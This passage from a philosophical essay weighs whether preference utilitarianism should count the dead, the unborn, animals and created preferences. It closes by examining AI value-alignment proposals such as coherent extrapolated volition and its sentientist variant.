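A less drastic option is to keep the dead in the sum but disregard wishes that rested on false beliefs or on conditions that no longer hold. Suppose 200 villagers each want, with strength 10, to build a clinic, and the only suitable site is an old burial ground with 3,000 graves. Everyone buried there wanted, with strength 1, to lie undisturbed. The dead win by 3,000 to 2,000. But if 1,200 of them wanted this only because they thought scattered bones could not rise at the Last Judgement, and we think they were wrong, the villagers win by 2,000 to 1,800. If another 800 wanted to lie undisturbed only for as long as relatives visited, and the last visit was a century ago, the villagers win by 2,000 to 1,000.

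For humanity as a whole, the dead outweigh the living only if the average dead person left wishes that amount to more than about 7 percent (1/13.7) of a living person's preferences. The true figure may well be lower. About half of the dead were born before the year 1, and we know almost nothing about what most of them wanted. The Bureau thinks that life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of human history, so a great many of the dead were small children, who seldom have wishes about what happens after they die.

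Some wishes pass these tests. Stemplowska accepts that a goal makes sense only in its context and that we know less about it as that context changes. But she thinks we can be fairly sure that parents would still want their descendants to do well, and that those who wanted to be remembered would be happy to be remembered by people very different from themselves. She adds that a person should want only a fair share of other people's memory, and that the political projects of the dead must leave room for the democratic decisions of the living.

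Letting the living decide which wishes of the dead were mistakes is also dangerous, because the living often have an interest in the answer. The villagers want their clinic, and none of the 3,000 can defend their religious beliefs. One commenter on Chen's post treats the dead like living people who refuse to change their minds whatever the evidence, and so gives their views less weight. This seems fair when judging who is likely to be right about a fact, but it is a poor reason for disturbing a grave, because a preference utilitarian doesn't normally discount a stubborn person's wish to be left alone.

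### Wills for the benefit of the living

We can explain why people honour wills without giving any weight to the preferences of the dead. Living people feel more secure when they expect others to carry out their wishes. One of Chen's commenters says it makes her happy now to know that her partner would continue certain projects if she died, and that he would find it hard to convince her of this if it were not true. We might also hope that if we respect our predecessors' wishes, our successors will respect ours, though another commenter doubts that this is the best way to influence them.

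This probably explains the law well enough. It gives most protection to the recently dead, since carrying out the wishes of an eleventh-century peasant makes nobody today feel safer. Stemplowska sees no reason for such a difference between murder victims. If we knew as much about a victim from the eleventh century as about one from the twenty-first, and could do as much for both, she thinks that favouring the recent victim just for being recent would resemble favouring our own species.

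The explanation also doesn't show that the preferences of the dead have no weight, which would take a separate argument. Honoring a will can both reassure the living and satisfy the preferences of the dead, just as keeping a promise to a friend can help both the friend and everyone who relies on promises.

Excluding the dead because we can no longer affect them assumes what is in dispute. If "affecting" someone means changing her experiences, we can't affect a dead woman by reading her diary, but we can't affect a living woman by secretly reading hers either. If it means making a difference to whether she gets what she wanted, we can affect both. Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, thinks that events after people die can be good or bad for them. *Whether to Care About the Desires of the Dead* argues that we can consistently define fulfilment either way, so it makes little sense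 to ask which definition is true, and we have to choose the one that fits our ethics. That seems right, but it means we can't use the definition as a reason to count or exclude the dead.

Stemplowska imagines that others have unjustly ruined the reputations of two people, one dead and one alive, and that we can restore only one reputation. The living victim will never find out or be affected in any other way. Stemplowska thinks the living victim then has no priority over the dead one. In ordinary cases she would usually help the living first, because we can do far more for them.

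A rule against counting the dead would also have strange effects on the living. Suppose a woman wants the rhinoceros to survive until 2200. If a preference counts only when its holder is alive to see it satisfied, hers never counts, even today. If it counts only while she is alive, our reason to protect the rhinoceros weakens on the day she dies, although neither the animals nor what she wanted for them has changed.

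### Counting people who do not exist yet

It is easier to argue for counting the unborn. They will feel the effects of what we do, and *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a blog post, compares distance in time to distance in space. We don't think a stranger's suffering matters less because she lives in a country we have never visited, so it is hard to see why it should matter less because she lives in another century. (Some of the people who will exist depend on our choices, which is a separate problem.)

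Their numbers then become overwhelming. If there will be 12,500 future people for every living one, a loss of strength 100 to each living person is outweighed if each future person gains a little more than 0.008. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, a gain of about a trillionth each would be enough. *Strong Longtermism Is Simply Correct* concludes that nearly all the expected impact of our actions is on future people.

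But the unborn, like the ants, influence a decision only if it affects them. Greaves and MacAskill agree that the expected effects of some decisions fade so quickly that the near future matters most. They think this is false of acts that could move the world into one lasting state instead of another, such as those that make human extinction more or less likely. So the unborn would not outvote the living on most decisions, but they would on those with the most lasting consequences.

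We also know very little about what future people will want. One of Chen's commenters notes that we can't predict their religions, whereas we can be confident that past people would not want us to dynamite the Hagia Sophia. If future people are as likely to want something as to want its opposite, equally strongly, their expected preferences cancel out and the living decide. But they have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose there is a 50.01 percent chance that all 10¹⁴ future people will want us to preserve a certain building and a 49.99 percent chance that they will all want us to demolish it, with strength 1 in either case. Their expected preferences then favour preservation by 20 billion, more than twice the number of people alive.

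Nobody can estimate such a probability to a hundredth of a percent, so overriding eight billion people on this basis would be foolish. But the formula has no rule for ignoring weak evidence, so anyone who uses it has to add one.

### Discounting the future

Economists often give future benefits less weight the further away they are. Suppose 100 million people are born every year forever, and we discount each person's preferences by 1 percent for every year until her birth. All future people together then count as much as ten billion living people, slightly more than are alive now. At 2 percent they count as much as five billion, so the living are in the majority. At 0.1 percent they count as much as 100 billion. Changing the discount rate by a percentage point or two can therefore change who outvotes whom.

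We have good reason to discount future people's preferences for the chance that those people will never exist, but Greaves and MacAskill's estimates already allow for that. Any further discount would treat a preference as less important merely because of its date. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley reject this in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* because they think the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

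Discounting becomes stranger if we also count the dead. If people's weight falls by 1 percent with each later year of birth, somebody born a thousand years ago counts for about 21,000 times as much as somebody born today. We can avoid this by giving people less weight the further they are from the present in either direction. But then the weights have to change each year, and each generation gives itself the most weight, which seems to favour whoever is deciding.

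### Representing only basic needs

A more modest proposal is to represent only the basic needs of future people, because we know they will want food, clean water and protection from disease, but don't know what music they will like. This would stop us from inventing preferences for them that happen to match our own. The proposal suits the unborn much better than the dead, who often left detailed wishes but no longer need anything.

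Limiting future people's preferences in this way does little to offset their numbers. Each of 10¹⁴ people will want clean water very strongly, so in any real conflict their need would outweigh everything the living want, including our own need for clean water. To protect the living, we would also have to limit how future people's claims add up.

John Rawls instead asked what rules people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to. *What We Owe the Future* explains that they would want to prevent earlier generations from stripping later ones of resources. They would also have a reason to protect a small generation, because they might belong to it, whereas adding up preferences gives the living no such protection.

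### When the dead and the unborn disagree

In the villagers' clinic case, the dead and the unborn want opposite things. If the clinic will also serve 5,000 people who are not yet born, each of whom will want it with strength 10, the case for building it rises from 2,000 to 52,000, and the 3,000 dead lose easily. Even on the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, the unborn outnumber the dead by about a thousand to one, so the dead will usually lose when the two groups conflict. *Longtermism and Its Limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with the far future, seems unable to capture the moral significance of the past. A preference utilitarian could count the preferences of the dead, but they would seldom change the result.

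In practice, the dead can have far more influence than the sum would give them, because they acted first. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who takes over the world and, before he dies, hands power to a superintelligent AI whose goals match his. His preferences might then govern everyone for as long as civilisation lasts. If future people would rather govern themselves, their preferences would weigh heavily against this arrangement in the sum, but they might be unable to undo it.

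The dead and the unborn can also share a preference that the living oppose. Suppose people in the eighteenth century planted an oak forest that they wanted to last forever, and people in future centuries will want to walk in it, but everybody alive today would prefer the timber. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those yet to be born. The living are by far the smallest of these three groups, so they could be outvoted if we add up everyone's preferences.

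The dead could outvote everyone else only if the future turned out to be short. Chen asks whose preferences a utilitarian should satisfy if humanity will die out in ten years, since the people we make happy in the meantime will soon be dead too, like the people of 1800. At recent birth rates, about 1.4 billion people would be born in that time, so the dead would outnumber the living and the unborn together by more than ten to one. Another forum post, also called *What we owe the past*, says we should then try to improve past lives instead of future ones, provided that the dead had coherent wishes we can satisfy. It suggests that our ancestors all wanted their genes passed on, since they had children. Having children is weak evidence of that wish, because many people have had children without wanting them, and those who did want them may have given no thought to descendants a thousand years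 later.

### Animals leave few wishes

Far more animals than people have died, but they probably add very little to the preferences of the dead. A hen wants straw now, and nothing we do after her death can satisfy that preference. To leave a wish about what happens after her death, she would have to be able to think about a time when she no longer exists. *When does life end?* suggests that many animals may not even be capable of having desires, though great apes may be, and that wishes about what follows one's death involve reflecting on one's own desires. A chimpanzee who dies trying to protect her infant may be a borderline case, but there is no reason to think that dead ants left any preferences.

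Counting the dead would therefore increase the influence of humans compared with other animals, but counting the unborn would reduce it, because future animals will have preferences about their own time. If 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment and a new generation replaces them every year, about 2 × 10²² ants will live in the next million years. That is 200 million ants for each of the 10¹⁴ people expected over the same period, compared with 2.4 million living ants for each person alive today.

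## What if our choices decide which preferences will exist?

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who must decide whether to marry. If she marries, she will develop such high standards for marriage that she will wish she were single. If she stays single, she will be less demanding and will wish she were married.

| | Towards married life | Towards single life |
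|---|---|---|
| Attitude if she marries | −2 | 0 |
| Attitude if she stays single | 8 | 6 |

(In Bykvist's table of youth and old age, both rows belonged to one life. Here she will only ever have the attitudes in one row.)

If she marries, she will prefer single life by 2 points, and if she stays single, she will prefer married life by 2 points. So whatever a preference utilitarian does to try to give her what she wants, she will have an unsatisfied preference of strength 2.

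In most of the earlier examples, our act decided which preferences came true but not which preferences there were. Here the strengths in the formula depend on the act too, so we have to write

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(a) · fᵢⱼ(a)

If our choices decide which preferences will exist, we can raise total preference satisfaction by changing what beings want, as well as by giving them what they want.

We might judge a choice by the preferences the person will actually have. Bykvist tests this idea on a philosopher who can either take a job at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. Whatever he chooses will then turn out to have been best, so he would need to know what he is going to choose before he could work out what to choose. Whatever the woman does, by contrast, will turn out to have been a mistake.

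Telling her all this in advance would help if she wanted to be married only on the condition that she would still want it later, as in Parfit's example of wanting to swim when the moon rises only if he still wants to then. But if she thinks marriage is sacred, she may want it whether or not she will like it.

Bykvist himself compares how she would feel about each life while living it, as he does with youth and old age. She would rate married life at −2 if she were married and single life at 6 if she were single, so single life is better for her. She might regret not marrying, but he thinks her rating of 6 already reflects this, because it covers her whole life, including the regret.

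This seems a sensible answer for her. But if what matters is how people would feel about a life while living it, we can improve their lives by making them easier to please. Bykvist says his theory does not cover creating new preferences and then satisfying them.

### Changing people instead of their circumstances

Suppose ten villagers each want a bus service, with strength 5. If we provide one, the satisfied preferences add up to 50. For the same money, we could put a drug in the water that makes the villagers forget about buses and want the footpath they already have, with strength 6. The satisfied preferences would then add up to 60, so the drug is the better option if we simply add up preferences.

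Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that nothing in preference utilitarianism rules this out. We can satisfy a preference by changing the world or by changing the preference. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that removes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Total satisfaction would be highest if everybody were on the machine, so preference utilitarianism seems to imply that we should all use it.

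Zinke quotes a less extreme example from Parfit, who offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you all you need. If every satisfied desire adds to the sum, each morning's injection makes your life better, but few people would accept the offer.

We can't avoid these results by forbidding all attempts to change what people want. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would be right to interest her in painting or sport. Or suppose a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one of them wants to go to the sea and the other to the mountains. A friend might try to change one partner's mind.

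Zinke therefore considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences and change them only when we can't. The villagers would get their buses, and the parents could still encourage their daughter to paint. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this rule. The natural reason for the rule is that people should be the authors of their own preferences, but in preference utilitarianism such authorship has no value of its own.

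The rule also offers little protection to minorities. It allows us to change conflicting preferences but doesn't specify whose. This hardly matters in the honeymoon case, but when a majority and a minority want incompatible things, it will usually be easier to change the minority's preferences, because fewer individuals hold them.

### A majority that shapes the next generation

In an earlier example, 60 people in a town wanted a policy, each with strength 1, and 40 opposed it, each with strength 2. The policy lost by 80 to 60. Now suppose that 100 children will one day replace these adults. If the town rejects the policy and the children grow up divided in the same way, the opponents get what they want in both generations, for a score of 80 + 80 = 160. If the 60 adopt the policy and use the schools to teach every child to want it with strength 2, the score is 60 + 200 = 260, so the policy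 now wins, although it lost when we counted only the adults.

The score would be higher still, at 80 + 200 = 280, if the town rejected the policy and taught every child to oppose it. But the opponents can do that only if they run the schools. The score rises when people agree, whatever they agree about, so whoever controls the schools and newspapers can choose which option will score higher. A majority like Tocqueville's could then claim that the preferences of later generations justify what it did.

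The 40 adults who lose at least know that they have lost, but the children will grow up content, so we will find nothing wrong if we look only at their satisfaction.

### Is it the satisfaction that matters, or the thing wanted?

Our view of these cases may depend on what a preference utilitarian thinks is good in itself. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about this in *Value Based on Preferences*. In *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter essay in Swedish, Rabinowicz (1996) gives the example of people who want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. For Österberg, what is good is that these people get what they want. For Rabinowicz, it is the rainforest's survival, which is good because they want it.

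Suppose we could cut the forest down and give everybody a pill that makes them want farmland just as strongly. On the satisfaction view, nothing of value would be lost. On the object view, we judge the outcome by the preferences we actually have, so if we want the forest to survive even in a future where nobody cares about it, its loss would be bad. The object view also gives us a reason to provide the villagers' buses, because they want buses now and the drug would not bring them any.

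Rabinowicz connects the two views with different pictures of the moral person. One is a spectator who wishes others well from a distance and may not share any of their aims. The other is a participant who takes on other people's preferences as her own, much as Hare's teacher does with his students. Rabinowicz also finds it hard to see why satisfying our wishes would be the only thing of value if everything we wished for were worthless. Someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity is usually interested in relativity, and may not care about having one more satisfied preference.

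Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, also favours the object view, but thinks the two views may give the same answer about how well off any given person is. He mentions a reviewer's suggestion that they could still differ about prospects that never come about. That difference would matter here, because whenever we choose between changing people and leaving them as they are, one of the two prospects never comes about.

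The object view has a serious drawback, because it gives a special role to the preferences people actually have, and our choice may decide which preferences those are. On this view, villagers who have not taken the drug should have buses. Once they have taken it, they actually want the footpath, and curing them would be as hard to justify as drugging them was. It would be just as hard to justify changing the opinions that a generation learned from the majority's schools. So the view protects whatever preferences people have at the time, including those that somebody else gave them.

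Rabinowicz admits that he can't easily explain why only actual preferences should count. He says that we favour what is actual in other matters too, since the horrors of merely possible worlds don't trouble us, and that this may be a brute fact. If we tried to take on every possible point of view, they might cancel each other out. Bykvist replies that we sometimes want to compare lives for people who don't exist. We might ask which of two lives would have been better for a child we never conceived. The child has no actual preferences, but how well off someone is must ultimately depend on her own preferences rather than ours.

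The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö doubted that the object view is preference utilitarianism at all. It looked to him like a list of good things combined with a theory of what puts them on the list. Rabinowicz answered that the line between the two kinds of theory isn't sharp. Even so, accepting the object view means giving up the simple idea that it is good for people to get what they want, whatever that is.

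### Wanting to keep the preferences one has

The villagers would probably object to the drug. Suppose each of them also wants, with strength 2, to keep their current preferences. Providing the buses then scores 50 + 20 = 70, and the drug scores 60.

In defense of the drug, Zinke replies that we should start by changing people's preferences about their own preferences. If the drug also makes each villager glad, with strength 2, to have taken it, it scores 60 + 20 = 80. Adding these higher-order preferences to the sum protects people only as long as nobody can change those preferences too.

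In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve thinks our interest in having the preferences we want to have is too important to treat in this way. Being someone's friend involves wanting to keep caring about her. Someone who didn't mind which values he had, or who ranked them by how easy they were to satisfy, could not be committed to any person or cause.

In Voorhoeve's example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school. If he did, he would lose interest in art and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scores how highly Paul ranks each life, including the preferences he would have in it, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. As an artist, Paul gives the artist's life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. If he became a banker, he would give the banker's life 1.

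If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, as Bykvist does, business school makes him better off (1 versus 0.8). This ignores what he now wants to become. If we judge by his present preferences, he should stay an artist (0.8 versus 0.3). But if he becomes a banker anyway, we would have to keep judging his life by values he no longer holds, and we would think that turning him back into an artist did him good, however much he disliked the idea.

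If we averaged the two judgements, weighted by how long Paul holds each set of preferences, his preferences as an artist would outweigh his present ones, as happened with Tom's sister.

Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on satisfying preferences can fully respect people's own views of their lives. He suggests using a list of things that people with very different values can recognise as important, such as health, leisure and family life, together with whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want. Judged by this list, drugging the villagers would be a loss however happy it made them. But the list is a standard for judging preferences, so a preference utilitarian who adopted it would no longer be adding up preferences alone.

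### Adaptive preferences

Someone might accept that preferences can change and object only to certain ways of changing them. Voorhoeve sets aside changes that result from coercion, oppression, tampering with someone's mind or unduly limiting circumstances, because they might discredit the person's new view of her own welfare. A rule against counting preferences formed in these ways would exclude those produced by the drug, but perhaps not those produced by business school.

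The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster developed a test of this kind in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people come to want less because they can't get more, without noticing that this is why. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which he thought could be a sign of freedom. Unlike the fox, the teenager who takes up painting because she knows she can't sing would pass the test.

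But many harmless preferences would fail this test. Most adults have stopped wanting to be footballers or ballerinas without deciding to, and it would be strange to discount their contentment for that reason. The test also doesn't tell us what to count instead. We can count what the villagers wanted before the drug, but children who learned their views at school had no earlier views to count.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), was concerned with women who accept lower pay, poor nutrition or violence because they have never known anything else. She proposed judging people's situations by a list of central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and to control one's surroundings. By this standard, a woman can have too little food even if she is satisfied with it, and we don't need to trace where her preference came from. One drawback, shared with Voorhoeve's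 list and Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, is that the standard doesn't come from the preferences. Another is that people with power may dismiss what poor women say they want as mere adaptation.

The difference between the two approaches is even clearer with animals. Suppose a breeder produces hens that don't mind being in cages. These hens never wanted anything else, so none of them has lowered her expectations, and their preferences pass Elster's test. We could say that a hen should be able to spread her wings whether or not she wants to, but that relies on an idea of what is good for hens that doesn't depend on their preferences.

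### Creating beings who are easy to please

The breeder has also done something that no drug could do, which is to create new beings along with their preferences. Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds would make this much easier. Suppose a company can build ten million sentient programs, each of which wants, with strength 1, that 7 should be a prime number. As soon as the programs exist, they add ten million to the total, and nobody has to do anything to satisfy them. If running them takes electricity from 50,000 people who each lose 100 as a result, the people's losses come to five million, and the sum favours the programs. (Adrià Moret, whose proposal for an AI would include all sentient beings, has suggested a special rule for new ones.)

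The essayist Leslie Stephen made a similar argument about pigs in 1896, long before computers. He wrote that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without that demand there would be far fewer pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. If we kill a pig painlessly and breed another whose life is as pleasant as the rest of the first pig's life would have been, the new life is supposed to make up for the lost one. Singer notes that the argument can't justify factory farming, because the animals' lives are hardly pleasant. The argument would also apply to human beings with the mental life of an infant.

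Singer thought that animals with no sense of their own future might be replaceable but that people were not, because people want to go on living. In his review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a person's wish to live, new preferences created to replace that wish should be able to outweigh it too. Suppose we kill someone who wants to live with strength 100 and create someone who wants to live with strength 101. If we simply add up preferences, this seems to be a small improvement.

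### A ledger with no credits

Singer answered that creating a preference and then satisfying it is, in itself, neither good nor bad. We have a reason to give water to someone who is thirsty, but no reason to make someone thirsty so that she can drink. We do take walks to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating it. Singer compared an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger, and said that satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

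The German philosopher Christoph Fehige defended a very similar view in 1998, which he called antifrustrationism. He imagined painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe we have done her any good. Fehige concluded that we should aim to minimize frustrated preferences rather than maximize satisfied ones.

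Scoring a frustrated preference as −1 instead of 0 made no difference in the cycling teacher's case, but it can matter in the villagers' case because their preferences depend on what we do. The ledger view scores frustration as −1 and satisfaction as 0. The result also depends on whether the wish for buses still counts after the drug has removed it.

| Score for satisfied / frustrated | Provide buses | Drug, old wishes no longer count | Drug, old wishes still count |
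|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 / −1 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The ledger rules out the drug only if the old wishes still count. Otherwise both options score 0, because wiping out a preference clears the debit just as satisfying it does. Likewise, if a person's wish to live stops counting when she dies, killing her leaves no debit. So Singer's reply to Hart works only if we count at least some preferences that nobody still has, which brings back the difficulties about given-up preferences and the dead.

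The ledger also doesn't prevent the majority from using the schools to spread its preference. If the town rejects the policy and the children grow up divided, 60 people in each generation who want it with strength 1 are disappointed, for a score of −120. If the town adopts the policy and teaches every child to want it, only the 40 present opponents are disappointed, for a score of −80. The children will have some opinion about the policy whatever we do, and the fewest preferences go unsatisfied when everybody wants the same thing.

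The ledger view's main attraction is that it explains why it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery, although we have no duty to create a happy one. The miserable child would have many frustrated preferences, and each would be a debit we could never cancel. But suppose a child would have 999 satisfied preferences and one frustrated one, each of strength 1. On the ledger view her life scores −1, so it would be better not to create her, other things being equal. Since satisfying a created preference adds nothing on this view, even a child who got everything she wanted would score 0, and creating a happy being could never be good in itself.

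Fehige accepted this conclusion, but Singer found it hard to. He compared a universe without any sentient life to one in which several billion people enjoy love, friendship and meaningful work, though they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires. It seemed obvious to him that the second is better, so he added a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences, such as happiness or knowledge. He admitted that a preference utilitarian could refuse to add it and explain our reaction as an evolved instinct to have children.

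### McMahan's dilemma

In *Are animals*, McMahan (2025) argues that the ledger view is wrong about what desires do for us. The view fits thirst fairly well, because wanting water usually matters only if we are going to stay alive. But people also have desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to write a book or bring up a child, which the philosopher Bernard Williams called categorical desires. We are born without these, so if acquiring and fulfilling them only brought us back to where we started, nobody could ever be well off as far as their preferences are concerned. McMahan adds, following Bertrand Russell, that striving for things we don't yet have is part of a happy life.

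He also thinks Singer's additional kind of value doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a new person's life would contain happiness worth 1,000 and frustrated preferences worth 5. If happiness can outweigh frustration, it is good to create her. But her net value of 995 would also outweigh an existing person's wish to live, if that wish had a strength of 100, so existing people would still be replaceable. If no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated preference, existing people aren't replaceable, but it is wrong to create anyone who would have even one frustrated preference. The philosopher Leslie Francis made a related point in a comment on Singer's chapter, arguing that unless debits have absolute weight, something else can outweigh them.

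Singer could give happiness a smaller weight without removing it. If happiness counts for a hundredth as much as preferences do, the new life is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, which doesn't justify killing anybody. But twenty-one such lives would justify killing one person, by 105 to 100. McMahan argues, without using numbers, that existing people may be replaceable many for one even if they are not replaceable one for one.

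### Counting only the preferences that will exist anyway

On preference-affecting views, it is good to satisfy the preferences there are, but not to create preferences so that we can satisfy them. One version counts only preferences that will exist whatever we choose. It counts the villagers' wish for buses but not the wish the drug would give them, so buses win by 50 to 0. In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being offered a pill that would replace his love of his family, philosophy and mountain biking with tastes for television and mindless work that he could satisfy more fully. On this version he should refuse the pill, as most people would surely want him to.

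Counting only the preferences that will exist whatever we choose doesn't help the woman who is wondering whether to marry. She will want to be single only if she marries, and married only if she stays single, so both preferences depend on her choice. In the town, only the adults' preferences count for now, and the policy loses by 80 to 60. But the majority could still teach the children to want the policy and adopt it a generation later, when the children's preference will be as real as anyone's.

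The view has its worst results when we create new beings. If created preferences don't count, we have no reason to create a happy child for her own sake, but also no reason to avoid creating one whose every desire would go unsatisfied. For this reason, Singer and McMahan both reject any theory that counts only those who will exist anyway. We could change the rule so that frustrated created preferences count against an act but satisfied ones don't count in its favour. For new beings, this is equivalent to the ledger view, and it implies that it is better not to create a child with 999 satisfied preferences and one frustrated one.

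McMahan suggests that Singer could have combined three claims: satisfying preferences that exist independently of our choice is a positive good, creating happy lives is good for a separate and weaker reason, and creating miserable lives is still objectionable. This avoids the conclusion that having children is wrong. But as long as the weaker reason has some weight, enough happy new lives would justify killing someone who wants to live. McMahan believes that only a constraint against killing can properly protect that person, and he rejects utilitarianism partly for that reason.

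## How do proposals to give an AI this goal handle the two objections?

The best-known proposal for an AI that acts on everybody's preferences is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which he meant for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky edited, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider arguments as fast as it could, and understood and controlled themselves better. Similarly, if a friend asks for orange juice and you have only lemonade, you bring her lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew there was no orange juice.

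The AI would act only where these improved wishes mostly agree. Nearly everyone would presumably still want not to be killed, so the AI would protect people's lives. They would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so it would let them choose their own.

Preference utilitarians usually add up the preferences people have, whereas this AI would use the preferences they would have if they reflected in ways none of them has. These are similar to Harsanyi's "true" preferences, and some hostility should disappear in the same way. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man thinks he wants to ban green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them and change his mind.

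CEV also offers a partial answer to the problem of changing preferences. Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle for ever, but if they had told it to do what they would want after learning more, it might have outgrown that ideal. He counts a later change of mind as progress only if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better, since a civilisation might also change its values by accidentally drugging itself into bliss.

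By this test, the drug that made the villagers love their footpath would not change what the AI should do. The test is less helpful when somebody's tastes drift, as Parfit's did when he stopped wanting to be a poet. The extrapolated values might also look alien or undesirable to us now, as *Time to think about ASI constitutions* warns.

### When 51 percent agree on everything

Some conflicts would presumably remain after any amount of reflection. If the AI settled them by a vote, and 51 percent of people agreed on everything, they would win every vote, including one on whether to punish the other 49 percent for their religion, and nobody could vote the superintelligence out at the next election. In an ordinary democracy, different issues produce different majorities, so someone who loses a vote about taxes may win the next one about schools.

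Adding up the strengths of preferences would protect the 49 percent if they cared, on average, more than 1.04 times as much as the majority, as people facing punishment surely would.

Yudkowsky says that CEV need not be a majority vote, and that a few people with strong wishes might prevail over many with weak ones. He mentions Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which everyone has limited influence and can use more of it on the decisions they care about. Suppose 100 people each have 100 points to divide among 100 decisions. If 95 of them mildly favour keeping factory farms and put one point on each decision, while five vegans put all their points on closing the farms, the vegans win by 500 to 95. But the majority could keep the farms by putting six points each on that decision.

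A bargaining procedure can also give too much power to a hostile minority. The result of a bargain depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version everyone would then have an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this is dangerous if 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. Suppose that this hell is worth −100 to each of the others, and that an ordinary dictator would create a heaven worth 1 to each of them. If the parties fail to agree, an ordinary person's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. She would do slightly better to accept a deal that gives her nothing, so the 1 percent can demand control of the whole future in return for leaving everybody else alone. In a note he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use a random dictator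 as the fallback.

He also considers a majority that is selfish rather than cruel. Suppose 90 percent of people, however long they reflected, would want to own artificial people as slaves, and would enjoy it enough to outweigh the objections of the other 10 percent. His remedy is a yes-or-no vote on the AI's plan, based on the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to building the AI. If the plan fails the vote, the AI draws up another, leaving out any part of a person's will that would ignore everyone else's interests if it had the power. If the second plan also fails, the AI shuts down.

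This resembles Goodin's laundering, and it is somewhat fair, since people who are willing to override others have little ground to complain when they are overridden. But it protects the slaves only if the people who built the AI are kinder than 90 percent of humanity. The slaves, who are neither human nor yet in existence, have no vote at any stage.

### Why only living humans?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving animals out of the extrapolation. We may be wrong to think that they matter morally, and if we are right, our extrapolated selves will realise it and tell the AI to look after them. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. They might outvote us and choose a world in which they rule as "God-Emperors" over other, suffering animals.

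He admits that similar arguments would allow the AI's builders to leave out the rest of humanity, since we might be wrong about other people's importance too, and their extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. So he relies mainly on an argument about cooperation. People could easily fight over who controls a superintelligence, and they are most likely to avoid a fight if they settle on a simple rule that seems obvious to everyone, such as including "everybody now alive". Animals are not sponsoring the project and cannot withdraw their support, so nobody needs to include them to keep the peace.

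The dead don't need to be included either. Yudkowsky's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who can't come back to object. The AI could still consult him if most extrapolated people thought that would be fair.

A commenter on Arbital doubts that the rule is so obvious. Someone with many children might want to give weight to future generations, someone old-fashioned to include every human who has ever lived, and someone rich to weight people by their present influence. Giving everybody equal weight would also take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it seems unlikely to keep them from fighting.

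Yudkowsky does include small children and members of uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose the project either. He says ignoring powerless living people would make us "jerks", and that these people will live in the future the AI creates. Both points seem to apply equally to hens, if hens are sentient.

### Including every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (SCEV), which would aim at what all present and future sentient beings would agree that they want after much longer reflection in better conditions. SCEV would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

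His main argument compares CEV with two narrower versions of it. One would extrapolate only the wishes of men, and the other only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Men might decide, after enough reflection, that women's interests matter as much as their own. But women would have to rely on men to reach that conclusion, and hardly anyone would accept that risk if the AI could consult women directly. Under CEV, animals similarly have to rely on humans to decide that animals' interests matter.

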